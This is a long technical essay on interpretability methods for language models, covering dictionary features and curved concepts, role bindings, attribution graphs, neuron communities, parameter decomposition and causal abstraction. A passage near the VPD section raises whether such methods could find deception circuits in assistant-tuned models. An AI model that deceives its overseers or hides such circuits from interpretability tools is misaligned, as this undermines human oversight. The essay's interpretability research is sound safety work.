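Ten dictionary features can approximate the whole curve. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters, another from about 45 to 65, and so on. Two or three are active at a time, and their relative strengths indicate the position between them. The reconstruction leaves out nothing important, but the atlas has ten entries for one quantity.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) offers a stronger defence of single directions. It recovers curved structure from how strongly dictionary features activate, without using their directions. A curve could then be a pattern of one-dimensional features occurring together, with those features still the basic units.

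Even so, the reader of the atlas loses information that the dictionary as a whole preserves. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, trained five kinds of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B and found that each spread curved concepts over many partly redundant features. When the concept was calendar years, some features responded to years with the same last digit, and others to years in the same decade. A reader who opened an entry with the examples 1914, 1924 and 1934 would learn about years ending in 4, but not that the model has a timeline on which 1914 is next to 1915.

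Links between entries with similar directions, such as those in the Claude 3.0 Sonnet map, may not fix this. In tests on colours, days and temperature, Bhalla and colleagues could not recover the groups from the similarity of the features' directions. They had more success with the Ising model, a statistical model that estimates whether two features tend to activate together or exclude each other after accounting for the influence of all the others. They also found a group they had not been looking for, which represents how imprecise a scientific measurement is. But features that contribute to several concepts blur these groups, and Bhalla and colleagues regard the method as a workaround.

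Adding a single feature is also a poor way to steer a curved concept. Suppose the dictionary has one feature for each weekday, pointing from the centre of the circle to that day. Adding the Tuesday feature to a Monday activation gives (1, 0) + (0.62, 0.78) = (1.62, 0.78), which is halfway between the two days in direction and 1.8 times as far from the centre as either. Reaching Tuesday also requires removing Monday, which is not recorded in the Tuesday entry.

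Cataloguing features instead of curves also makes the description of the computation longer. To detect the end of a line, Claude's attention heads rotate the curve for the character count to line it up with a similar curve for the line width. If ten features covered each curve, an atlas could list this operation as up to 100 interactions between pairs of features. Gurnee and colleagues call this a complexity tax, though they found the features useful for discovering the mechanism. Describing the curve took much more manual work, and would be difficult for a concept without an obvious scale.

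Covering curves may also use up space in the dictionary. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) shows that an SAE trained on a simple circle can slightly reduce its loss by adding more and more features around it, and suggests that this could leave rarer concepts without features. An atlas can keep the dictionary features as entries and add an entry for each group of features that records their order and the subspace they share.

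### Words and their roles

"The dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" contain the same words. If a model represented a sentence as a sum of one vector per word, it would represent the two sentences identically. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem. In 1990, Paul Smolensky proposed a solution called a tensor product representation, which combines the vector for each word, or filler, with a vector for its role in the sentence.

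As a small example, let dog be (1, 2) and cat be (3, 1). The role of agent, the one who chases, is (1, 1), and the role of patient, the one being chased, is (1, −1). The tensor product, written ⊗, multiplies each number in the filler by each number in the role:

| | Agent (1, 1) | Patient (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Dog (1, 2) | (1, 1, 2, 2) | (1, −1, 2, −2) |
| Cat (3, 1) | (3, 3, 1, 1) | (3, −3, 1, −1) |

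Leaving out the verb, which would have its own role, the two sentences become

dog ⊗ agent + cat ⊗ patient = (4, −2, 3, 1)

cat ⊗ agent + dog ⊗ patient = (4, 2, 3, −1)

A simple linear step recovers the words. For the first sentence, averaging the first two numbers and then the last two gives the agent, (1, 2), or dog. Taking half the difference within each pair gives the patient, (3, 1), or cat.

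Each combination is still a direction, so a dictionary could list "dog as agent" and "dog as patient" as two features. But in this example the two are perpendicular, so their directions would not show that both involve a dog. Listing every combination of 10,000 nouns and 20 roles would also take 200,000 entries, whereas an atlas of fillers and roles needs 10,020 entries and the rule for combining them.

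McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether networks use this structure when nobody has built it in. They fitted a tensor product formula to a network's activations, fed the formula's output to the rest of the network in place of the real activations, and checked whether the answers stayed the same. The answers nearly always stayed the same in small networks that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of letters, if the roles were positions counted from both ends of the list. A formula that gave every letter the same role failed.

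In seven language models, McCoy and colleagues examined the activation at the full stop after a sentence. They trained a separate network to reconstruct the sentence from that activation, then gave it the formula's approximation instead. When the formula used roles for subject, verb and object, the network reconstructed every simple test sentence. This shows what the activation contains, but not that the language model uses it, so they also replaced the input's activations with approximations in all layers of GPT-OSS-20b during tasks in arithmetic, logic, coding and grammar. The model's behaviour remained largely unchanged. When they moved "clever" from the subject to the object in the activations for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the model behaved as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

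The formula also worked for combinations that were not in the fitting data, such as "scientist" as a subject when the data included the word only in other roles. This is the best evidence against the model using a separate, unrelated vector for every combination, because the vector for a new combination could not then be predicted from the others.

*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* fits the formula to sentences such as "the actor will see the chef". The formula accounts for over 90% of the variance in models designed to produce sentence vectors, and over 60% in ordinary language models. The paper also shows how familiar directions could follow from role structure. In the example above, replacing dog with cat as the agent always adds (2, 2, −1, −1), whatever the patient is. Differences between sentences therefore behave like the analogies among word vectors, and linear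 probes built from the formula perform about as well as trained ones. But replacing dog with cat as the patient adds (2, −2, −1, 1), so a steering vector for one role would not work for the other.

In both papers, the researchers had to supply the roles, and most of the sentences followed templates. Grammatical roles may not be the right ones. On more complex sentences, positions counted from both ends fitted the activations at the full stop much better than grammatical roles did, so an entry labelled "agent" might stand for "second word from the start". A richer set of roles can also reproduce a simpler one, so a good fit doesn't identify the set that the model uses.

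### When two lists describe the same activation

Cataloguing planes, curves and role bindings changes what an entry is, but still assumes that the entries active on a text add up to the model's activation. Some interpretability researchers question this assumption with a thought experiment. Suppose a model represents 1,000 animals in a 50-dimensional subspace whose axes are attributes such as size, furriness and tail length. "Elephant" is a particular mixture of these attributes. Some circuits read the elephant direction to look up facts about elephants. Others read the size direction, which the model also uses for houses and economies. By the criterion of use, both "elephant" and "size" are concepts of the model.

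But a dictionary cannot list both elephant and its attributes at the strengths the circuits read. For simplicity, let elephant = 0.8 × size + 0.6 × trunk, where size and trunk are perpendicular directions of length 1. On a text about an elephant, a circuit that reads the elephant direction receives 1, and one that reads size receives 0.8. A dictionary can rebuild the activation as 1 × elephant, or as 0.8 × size + 0.6 × trunk. If it included all three at these strengths, their sum would be twice the activation. Halving the strengths would correct the sum, but the dictionary would then report elephant at 0.5, and the elephant circuit would appear to get the other half of its input from size and trunk.

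With all 1,000 animals, listing only attributes or only animals does not help much. A circuit that stores one fact about elephants has up to 50 connections if the atlas lists only attributes, and a circuit that reads size has up to 1,000 if it lists only animals.

Critics reply that the attributes are the real units, because this model could not distinguish an elephant from a rabbit with all the same attributes. In their view, it has no concept of an elephant, only of a large grey animal with a trunk. Adding another 50 dimensions that identify each animal independently of its attributes lets the model tell the two apart. Some circuits still read whole animals while others read single attributes, so a list of animals or a list of attributes still makes some of the circuits look complicated.

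The thought experiment shows that a dictionary can misdescribe how a model uses its concepts even when every concept is a direction, though it doesn't establish how often real models are like this. Researchers who accept the argument propose splitting the model's weights into separate computations and finding its concepts in what each computation reads and writes.

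## The case for cataloguing circuits and pieces of the weights

A label such as "Texas" identifies what a unit stands for, but not how the model computes it or uses it. Both matter for correcting a wrong answer or predicting the model's behaviour on unfamiliar text. *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) compares a network's parameters to the binary file of a compiled program. Activations are then like the values the program holds in memory while it runs. An engineer can read intermediate results from memory, but needs the instructions to see how the program computed them. On this view, an atlas should list computations, either as circuits or as pieces of the weights.

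### Features of the activations and features of the model

The main argument against starting from activations comes from *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post written at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. The post distinguishes features of the activations, which help describe the statistics of a layer, from features of the model, which the model uses in its computations. Sparse autoencoders look for features of the activations, which may not be features of the model.

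For example, data contains regularities that a model never learns to use. Suppose a model receives two numbers, x and y, and every pair in its data lies on some complicated curve. The curve will be visible in the activations even if the model treats x and y as unrelated. An atlas based on the activations could then include a relationship that does not affect the model's behaviour.

A dictionary can also divide a real structure incorrectly. Suppose a layer represents red squares, red circles, blue squares and blue circles, and later layers read colour and shape separately. A sparse autoencoder with four features will learn one for each combination, because then only one feature is active at a time instead of two. A second model could have the same activations in this layer, but later neurons that respond only to particular combinations, such as red squares. The dictionary would be the same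 for both models, so it would be wrong about at least one of them.

Finally, a computation can leave by-products in the activations. Suppose an MLP computes the absolute value of a number x with two neurons. One outputs x when x is positive, the other outputs −x when x is negative, and each is otherwise zero. Their activations are (3, 0) for x = 3 and (0, 3) for x = −3. The rest of the model receives only the sum, so only the direction (1, 1) matters. But the activations all lie along the two axes, so a sparse dictionary would list "x is positive" and "x is negative". Only the output weights show that the model discards this distinction. The post describes a harder case, in which 40,000 neurons compute 80,000 functions, each involving ten neurons. There, a dictionary might find many directions that look interpretable because each relates to some function, but miss the ones that later layers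 read.

Commenters on *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* suggested testing each feature by intervention. That works for the unused curve, because changing it would not affect the output. It works less well for the coloured shapes, because adding a "red square" vector also changes what any later colour neurons receive. The output can therefore change no matter how the model divides the space.

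Another reply is that an atlas exists for people, who can translate between its entries and the concepts the model uses. If the model uses "red" and the atlas lists "red square" and "red circle", a reader can add up the influence of the two entries. But with 50 colours and 50 shapes, the reader would have to add up 50 entries to learn what "red" does. However, a sparse autoencoder's training does not always favour combinations. If three colours and three shapes are active at once, listing every combination takes nine active features, while listing colours and shapes separately takes six.

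The post answers that the same defence would justify keeping neurons, which describe an MLP's activations without error. If researchers have to study later computations to put the right features together, the activations alone were not enough. The post also concedes that this argument is not conclusive, and that ordinary transcoders and crosscoders have similar problems even though they use information from more of the model.

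Weights have the opposite weakness, because they don't show what a computation is about. One commenter points out that we can know every weight of a classifier that separates A from B and still know nothing about how safe it is until we know what A and B are. An atlas of computations therefore still needs example texts to give its entries meaning.

### Tracing one prediction

An attribution graph shows how much each active unit influenced other units and the output on one prompt. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) made one for a small language model completing "The princess lost". The model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 as the next word. It makes this prediction in two steps, from "princess" to female and from female to "her".

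The units in this graph are parameter subcomponents, small pieces of the model's weight matrices. Each one reads the incoming activation along one direction and writes along another. The researchers ran the model on the prompt and recorded how active every subcomponent was at every word. For each subcomponent A and each later subcomponent B, they then estimated

influence of A on B = (change in B per unit change in A) × (activation of A) × (importance of A)

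Importance is an estimate, from 0 to 1, of whether the model needs A at that word. As a hypothetical example, if each unit of A's activation adds 1.5 to B, A's activation is 2, and its importance is 1, then A's influence on B is 3. The calculation holds all other subcomponents fixed, so an effect that passes through a third subcomponent does not count as direct.

Even a simple prompt involves hundreds of subcomponents, so the researchers searched for a smaller set that still produced "her", and kept 150. Working backwards from the answer, they found that the largest influence on "her" came from a subcomponent in the last layer's attention, at the word "lost". When they removed it, the model's top prediction became "his". This subcomponent received its information from another attention subcomponent at the word "princess", which in turn depended on an MLP subcomponent in the first layer that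 is active on female names and texts about women. The model thus identifies a princess as female at the word "princess", and attention carries this information to "lost", where it raises the score of "her".

A second route begins at "lost". Subcomponents that are active on verbs feed into another that makes pronouns more likely, while the first route supplies the gender.

This is much more informative than a unit labelled "female", but the graph describes the model's computation on only one prompt. For "The prince lost", Bushnaq and colleagues found a graph of 160 subcomponents. It included 95 of the 150 subcomponents in the princess graph, including those on the verb route but not those that carried femaleness. The corresponding subcomponents for "prince" were also active in female contexts. When the researchers ran the princess prompt with only the six main subcomponents from the prince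 prompt, the model predicted "his". This suggests that the model predicts a male pronoun unless something contradicts it, which neither graph would show alone. An atlas entry should record which parts recur, on which texts, and what happens without them.

The influences in the graph can also be misleading, because they measure the effect of small changes. Suppose an attention head gives one position a score of 10 and another a score of 0. The first position then gets 99.995% of the attention. Changing the first score slightly would barely affect that share, so its estimated influence is only about 0.0005. Yet lowering it to 0 would reduce the share to 50%. Researchers also can't use an attribution graph to calculate what the model would do on a new prompt, since the graph records how strongly one unit affected another but not the function that connects them.

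### Circuits that recur across prompts

One way to find reusable circuits is to start with a list of concepts. In *CSP-Atlas*, Wilam (2026) did this for 106 Python concepts: 43 syntactic constructs, such as loops and import statements, and 63 built-in objects, such as "print" and "list". Wilam generated 63,800 prompts that each combine a construct with a built-in object, and ran them through an eight-layer OpenAI model trained on Python code. For each prompt, Wilam recorded the 2,048 coordinates of the vector that each MLP adds to the residual stream at the last token. The circuit for a loop consists of the coordinates that were active in loops with all 63 built-in objects, and the circuit for "print" consists of those that were active with "print" in all 43 constructs.

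All 106 concepts had a circuit under each of nine combinations of thresholds. This is weak evidence, because any coordinate active on all Python code would belong to every circuit. A better test used prompts that contain a keyword without its construct, such as the word "break" inside a quotation. At the strictest thresholds, the layer-5 circuits of six one-line constructs, including "break" and "import", had 16 coordinates in total, ten of which were active for the construct but not for the bare keyword. None of the 36 coordinates in the circuits for built-in objects passed the same test. The model therefore seems to respond to some syntax and not just to spelling. However, ten coordinates across six constructs is a small sample, and the average share of coordinates that passed, across all constructs with keywords, was below 10% at every setting.

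The entries are also incomplete as circuits. They list coordinates but not the connections between them, and each coordinate combines the outputs of many neurons. Wilam did not intervene on any of the coordinates, so some may have no effect on how the model handles Python.

*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) starts from the model instead of a list of concepts. The researchers ran Llama-3.1-8B on ten million prompts and estimated how much each neuron influenced the most likely next token. For each prompt, they kept the five most influential neurons in each layer, then linked neurons that appeared together more often than expected by chance. For example, two neurons that each appear on 1% of prompts would appear together on about 1,000 of the ten million by chance, so 5,000 would be strong evidence of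 a connection. A clustering algorithm then divided the neurons into groups, which the researchers call communities.

The researchers tested the communities on another ten million prompts, in three ways. Removing the community had to change the prediction. Keeping the community but removing the other MLP neurons in the same layers had to preserve it. Removing both had to change it, since otherwise the model did not need these layers and the second test would prove nothing. In the last two tests, they also kept a few "always on" neurons that are influential on a large share of prompts.

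They measured each change by the KL divergence between the original and altered models' probability distributions over the next token, which is zero when the two are identical. If the original model is certain of one token, the divergence is −log q, where q is the probability the altered model gives that token. A divergence of 0.053 then means q is about 95%, and 4.99 means q is about 0.7%.

One community promotes words that begin with a vowel after the article "an". After "Diagnostic services play an", the model normally predicts "essential", but without the community it predicts "crucial". The researchers studied six of its neurons, one in each of six layers, on 8,000 prompts ending in "an":

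| Change to the six layers | Median KL divergence |
|---|---|
| Remove the six neurons | 4.99 |
| Remove all MLP neurons except four that are always on | 3.15 |
| Keep only the six neurons and the four that are always on | 0.053 |

Keeping only ten of the 86,016 MLP neurons in these layers preserves the prediction well. But the other 26 layers and all the attention heads were still working normally, so the ten neurons are not the whole computation. Removing only the six neurons did more damage than removing nearly all the MLP neurons in these layers, perhaps because the remaining neurons kept promoting words that do not fit after "an".

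A list of single neurons could miss a community like this one. On 100 prompts, the researchers kept only the community and the always-on neurons in the six layers, then removed one member at a time. The average divergence stayed between 0.06 and 0.07 whichever member they removed, because the others compensated. An atlas built by testing each neuron separately might not list any of them as mattering for "an". Other communities are less redundant. In one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

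Shilov and colleagues found thousands of communities, including some for arithmetic, closing brackets and choosing between "is" and "are". At least one community passed the tests on 10.3% of the new prompts, compared with 3% for random groups. These communities often explained the contribution of only a few layers, and the share fell to 3.3% when the researchers required one community to account for at least 12 layers. Of the communities that the researchers classified, 42% belong to the largest class, which completes common phrases such as "each other". Only 3.7% deal with retrieval and computation, so this atlas describes how the model chooses words more than how it reasons.

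Some of the gaps come from the method, which examines only MLP neurons at the last token and so cannot find a circuit that reads a number at one position and adds it at another. Each clustering run also assigns a neuron to only one community, although a neuron may take part in several computations. The researchers partly addressed this by combining runs that divided the neurons into larger and smaller communities.

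### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition does not assume that neurons are the right parts. It splits the weight matrices themselves. Consider a matrix that turns the activation (x, y) into (x + y, x − y). Here are two ways to write it as a sum:

| | First part writes | Second part writes |
|---|---|---|
| Split A | (x, x) | (y, −y) |
| Split B | (x + y, 0) | (0, x − y) |

Each part is a rank-one matrix, so it computes one number from the activation and outputs a fixed direction scaled by that number. In both splits, the parts add up to the original matrix. Suppose that real texts produce only activations of the form (x, 0) or (0, y). Then for each activation, one part of split A outputs zero and the model needs only the other, whereas it needs both parts of split B. Split A is the better description because it separates computations that the model uses on different texts.

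In general, the method writes a weight matrix as

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + uₙvₙᵀ + Δ

Subcomponent i reads vᵢ · h from an activation h and writes (vᵢ · h)uᵢ. The remainder Δ is the part of the matrix that the subcomponents leave out, and training keeps it small. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can separate computations even when the model uses superposition.

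Researchers developed several methods of this kind on small artificial problems. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, 2025) looks for directions in the weights that explain how small changes to the weights alter the output on each input. Other methods remove parts and check the output. Goodfire's *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition* compares one of these, stochastic parameter decomposition, to Jenga, in which players pull blocks from a tower without toppling it. The stochastic method removes parts in random combinations. Its successor, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), also searches for the combinations that damage the output most.

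For every token, VPD uses a second network to estimate the causal importance g of each subcomponent. If g is 1, the subcomponent must stay at full strength. If g is 0, it should be possible to remove any amount of it without affecting the output. During training, VPD multiplies each subcomponent by

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r can be anything from 0 to 1. A subcomponent with g = 1 always has m = 1, while one with g = 0 can have any strength. VPD tries random values of r as well as values chosen to make the output as different as possible from the original model's. It penalises any difference in the output, and also penalises importance, so that each token relies on few subcomponents. A further penalty on frequently important subcomponents discourages the method from combining unrelated computations in one.

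Testing every combination matters because removing all the supposedly unimportant subcomponents together can hide their effects. Suppose one subcomponent raises the score of "her" by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, but removing either one changes it by 5, so VPD should count both as important.

The rule also makes it hard for the method to memorise. Without it, a decomposition could use a separate subcomponent to produce the right output for each of 1,000 texts, even if none of these subcomponents resembled anything in the model. Under VPD's rule, the other 999 can be switched on at the same time, and their combined output would usually ruin the prediction, so VPD should resist feature splitting. The rule also lets readers combine entries. If the model needs one set of subcomponents for one text and another set for a second text, the two sets together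 should still give the right output on both.

### What the subcomponents do

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. Their main decomposition has about 10,000 live subcomponents, meaning ones the model uses more than negligibly, and the model needs 205 of them for an average token. They then reran the method with between half and four times the capacity. Each run produced 6,500 to 7,000 subcomponents that were active at least once per million tokens. Transcoders, by contrast, used nearly all their available features, however many they had. The stable total suggests that VPD is responding to something in the model, though separate runs could reach the same total with different subcomponents.

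The results for attention are especially useful, because a neuron atlas has no entries for it. Most of the subcomponents that determine where the model attends span several attention heads. Leaving out the adjustment for the distance between the words, the score that one head gives to an earlier word is a sum of terms such as

(v_q · h)(u_q · u_k)(v_k · h′)

where h is the activation at the current word and h′ is the activation at the earlier one. The subcomponent with directions v_q and u_q comes from the query matrix, which determines what the current word looks for. The one with v_k and u_k comes from the key matrix, which determines what the earlier word offers. A pair contributes to the score only if each subcomponent finds what it responds to and their output directions match in that head.

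For example, one query subcomponent is active on verbs such as "is" and "seems", and its two main partners are active on "it" and "there". Together, they make the model attend from the verb back to the earlier word in phrases such as "it is" and "there seems", mainly in one head and less strongly in another. The pair for "it" sometimes connects a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. Another pair makes the model attend to the words just before the current one, and works across most heads in the layer. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed its query subcomponent, attention to recent words dropped sharply in all the heads that normally attended to them. An atlas of subcomponents can describe this behaviour in one entry instead of repeating it under several heads.

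Each subcomponent also has a known place in the weights, so researchers can edit it. Bushnaq and colleagues chose one that is active at the start of text emoticons and changed its output direction so that the model would complete them as a surprised face, ":o". The edit worked with limited side effects. Finetuning a small add-on to the same matrix did better than the edit with 947 training examples. With ten examples, finetuning had fewer side effects on nearby text but more elsewhere. The researchers acknowledge picking a favourable case, since few computations have subcomponents so specific to them.

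Whether VPD describes the model better than transcoders do depends on how the transcoders are trained. They are usually trained to reproduce the output of each MLP, while VPD is trained to preserve the model's final predictions. Replacing all four MLPs with transcoders trained in the usual way raised the loss more than using an equally sparse set of VPD subcomponents did. But when Bushnaq and colleagues trained the transcoders on the final predictions too, the best of them raised the loss by about 0.2, compared with about 0.4 for VPD.

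However, those transcoders were trained on activations from the original model. When each one received input containing the errors of earlier transcoders, they raised the loss by about 3. VPD raised it by between 0.32 and 0.42 in every arrangement tested. The transcoders seem to have learned to work together under particular conditions, without reproducing what each MLP does. The case for VPD is therefore that its parts keep working when conditions change, not that it needs fewer of them.

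Its labels are no more certain than those of other atlases. Language models wrote them from texts on which the subcomponents were important, and missed some functions that the researchers found by hand. Some subcomponents also have several functions. The one that helped identify the princess as female is also active in various unrelated contexts, perhaps especially scientific ones.

### Size and robustness

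Llama-3.1-8B has about 120 times as many parameters as the model in this experiment. Vigouroux and Sharkey write in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* that decomposing large models would take vast amounts of computing power. They propose recovering only the subcomponents for chosen inputs and leaving one large component to handle everything else. They used this method to extract the part of a small model that processes CSS, the language for styling web pages. The method would suit a team investigating a known behaviour, but an atlas built this way would have no entries for behaviours that nobody thought to investigate.

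Even for the small model, the decomposition is approximate. With all subcomponents switched on, the loss is 2.72, almost the same as the original model's 2.71. With only the subcomponents of above-zero importance switched on, the loss rises to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The subcomponents that VPD marks as unimportant therefore contribute noticeably together.

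The gap is larger in adversarial tests, in which an optimisation procedure searched for the most damaging way to weaken or remove subcomponents that VPD had marked as unimportant. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps and 40.2 after 320. If the original model had been certain of a word, a divergence of 40.2 would mean that the altered model gave that word a probability of almost zero.

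Bushnaq and colleagues suggest requiring a decomposition to be robust only to the removals that people are likely to make, on the texts they care about. Thousands of unused subcomponents may each cause a little interference, and a search can find a combination whose effects add up. A decomposition that withstood every possible attack would have to include all of these subcomponents, making the description much longer for the sake of combinations that no one would ever try. The narrower requirement is reasonable for someone editing emoticons, but it helps less in a search for hidden behaviour, where nobody knows in advance which removals and texts will matter.

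A commenter on *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* worries that its method, VPD, relies on subcomponents mattering on only a few tokens, while circuits behind deception might be active much more often once a model has had further training to act as an assistant. VPD can find computations that are nearly always active, such as the query subcomponent for attending to recent words, which is important on 96.7% of tokens. But its penalties discourage such subcomponents, and no one has tested it on a model known to deceive.

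### Where a circuit ends

There is no agreed rule for deciding which units belong to a circuit. For "The princess lost", Bushnaq and colleagues also searched for the smallest set of subcomponents that would predict "her", without the adversarial test. They found six, which form the main parts of the gender and verb routes:

| Subcomponents kept | Probability of "her" with only these on | Probability under adversarial removal of the rest |
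|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.895 | Below 0.0005 |
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |

The full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586, and both sets give it a higher one because they leave out computations that favour other words. The six are enough to produce the answer but not to explain why the full model's probability is lower. The set of 150 is more complete, but an adversarial choice of removals still lowers the probability below 0.586, so this set must also be missing something.

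Neuron communities raise the same difficulty. On the 100 prompts about "an", keeping all six neurons gave an average divergence of 0.06, and keeping just two gave 0.07. By the researchers' cut-off of 0.2, two neurons would be enough, but listing only two would hide the redundancy that protects the model when a neuron fails. Nguyen and colleagues had this problem even in a one-layer transformer. When they separated the contributions to completing the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", they could not tell which weights were useful, perhaps in other contexts, and which produced noise that the model tolerated.

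An atlas can avoid a single arbitrary boundary by listing the members of a circuit in order of contribution. Bushnaq and colleagues similarly suggest replacing VPD's mostly yes-or-no estimate of importance with a graded scale. A reader who wants the main idea could then read the six subcomponents behind "her", and one who plans to edit the model could read all 150. The entry would also have to state the prompts, the kind of removal and the cut-off, because changing any of these can affect which units are included.

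## The case for cataloguing functional roles

An entry for a circuit lists particular parts of one model. Another model may produce the same behaviour with different parts, so the entry won't apply to it. An atlas could instead list functional roles. A functional role is what something does in a computation, meaning what it depends on and what it affects. The neurons, attention heads or directions that fill a role in a given model are the role's carrier.

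### Induction heads and Marr's levels

Induction heads, which help a model continue repeated sequences such as "Ada Lovelace", are a simple example. The usual mechanism has two steps. At the first "Lovelace", a head in an early layer copies information from the previous position into the residual stream, marking that the word before was "Ada". When "Ada" appears again, the induction head attends to the position with that mark and raises the score of "Lovelace" as the next word.

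In 1982, the neuroscientist David Marr proposed describing any system that processes information at three levels:

| Level | Question | Answer for induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | What does the system compute, and why? | After "A B … A", it predicts B, because texts often repeat themselves |
| Algorithmic | Which steps and representations does it use? | It marks each word with the word before it, then searches for the mark that matches the current word |
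| Implementational | Which physical parts carry out the steps? | In GPT-2 small, heads in layers 2 and 4 leave the marks, and heads in layers 5 and 6 search for them |

A second model might follow the same steps with different attention heads, and would differ from GPT-2 only at the implementational level. A third might find the earlier "Ada", compute its position (word 12), and attend to word 13. It would compute the same thing with a different algorithm.

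The makers of a role atlas therefore have to choose how specifically to describe each role. The entry "continues repeated sequences" covers all three models, while "searches for marks left by the previous word" leaves out the third. Researchers can test for the difference by overwriting the mark at "Lovelace", which should stop only the models that search for marks from completing the name.

### Testing a role by exchanging values

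A role at the algorithmic level amounts to a claim that the network works like some simpler program. Causal abstraction is a theory of when such a claim is true. Researchers write the program as a set of variables, each computed from others, and map every variable to some part of the network. The program is an abstraction of the network if

τ(result of running the network under intervention i) = result of running the program under intervention ω(i)

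where τ translates states of the network into values of the program's variables, and ω translates interventions in the same way. The program then predicts what the network will do on ordinary inputs and also what it will do when someone interferes with it. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* proposes this, with some freedom in how one divides the network into variables, as the definition of what it takes for a system to carry out a computation.

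The usual test is an interchange intervention, in which researchers set a variable to the value it has on a different input. Consider a model that completes "The capital of the country where champagne is made is" with "Paris", and "The currency of the country where sushi comes from is" with "yen". The proposed program first works out the country from the clue, then looks up whatever the question asks about that country. Researchers run the champagne prompt while copying parts of the activation from the sushi prompt. The program predicts these answers:

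| Copied from the sushi prompt | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Paris |
| The country | Tokyo |
| The question | Euro |
| Both | Yen |

"Tokyo" is the most informative result because it answers neither prompt. If the copied part had contained the sushi prompt's final answer, the model would have output "yen".

The researchers still have to find the part of the activation that encodes the country. Suppose a layer has two neurons, with activations (3, 1) on the champagne prompt and (1, 5) on the sushi prompt. Later layers get the country from the sum, where 4 means France and 6 means Japan. They get the question from the first number minus the second, where 2 means "capital" and −4 means "currency". Copying only the first neuron's activation from the sushi prompt into the champagne prompt gives (1, 1), whose sum of 2 and difference of 0 match no country or question. Copying the sum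 while keeping the difference gives (4, 2), which means Japan and "capital". The exchange therefore works only after the researchers rotate the axes by 45 degrees.

Real networks can need this step too. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* describes a network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, as when both pairs match or neither does. Researchers proposed that the network checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. They could not map these results to sets of neurons, but the mapping worked after they rotated a layer's activations.

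Researchers optimise the rotation to make the exchanges succeed, then test it on new exchanges. The score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of exchanges after which the network gives the answer the program predicts.

### Whether any program fits any network

Philosophers have long worried that such matches are too easy to find. John Searle argued in 1992 that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, since some pattern in the movement of its molecules must correspond to the program's steps. Requiring the wall to respond to interventions as the program would is a stricter test, but it does not solve the problem if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that with such mappings, and under certain assumptions, any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs it,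 even when tested with interchange interventions.

The two most important assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations, and that at every layer some activation leads to each possible output. To see why these are enough, suppose a network has memorised the answers to all our prompts about capitals and currencies without working out which country each prompt is about. A flexible mapping can use a built-in table to match each prompt's activation to a country. When a researcher copies "Japan" into the champagne prompt, the mapping produces an activation that makes the network output "Tokyo". The exchange succeeds even though the country is represented only in the mapping, not in the network.

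Sutter and colleagues showed that an optimiser can find such mappings. They used Pythia language models and texts that introduce two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and end with "Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The proposed program has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. When the mapping was a neural network, the exchanges worked perfectly on models with random weights, which cannot do the task.

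One reply is to allow only simple mappings, such as rotations. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the accuracy of a linear mapping rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, while a complex mapping was nearly perfect from the start. A rotation can also isolate the plane in which a model arranges the weekdays, so this rule does not exclude curved concepts. But the rule needs a justification, because if a model stored a variable in a more complicated way, researchers who allowed only rotations would wrongly conclude that the variable was absent. Sutter and colleagues also found that linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that even a linear mapping can partly learn the task itself.

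A better reply is to test the mapping on unfamiliar cases. Sutter and colleagues trained a mapping on one set of names, and it failed when they tested it on another. A mapping that works as a lookup table has no entry for a new name, whereas a model that computes the variable should do so for new names too. Researchers can run this test without knowing in advance how the model stores information, but the new cases must differ enough from the old ones, since the complex mappings did work on new texts with familiar names.

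Researchers can also avoid fitting a mapping to the program in the first place, and the Jacobian lens does this.

### The Jacobian lens and the J-space

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) looks for a role that many concepts could share. The role comes from global workspace theory in neuroscience, which holds that a person becomes conscious of something when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. The person can then report it, keep it in mind and reason with it. Gurnee and colleagues asked whether some representations in language models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5, have these functions. They take no position on whether models have experiences.

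They began with reportability. For each layer ℓ, the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, averages the effect of small changes in the residual stream on what the model goes on to say:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_(final, t′) / ∂h_(ℓ, t)

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

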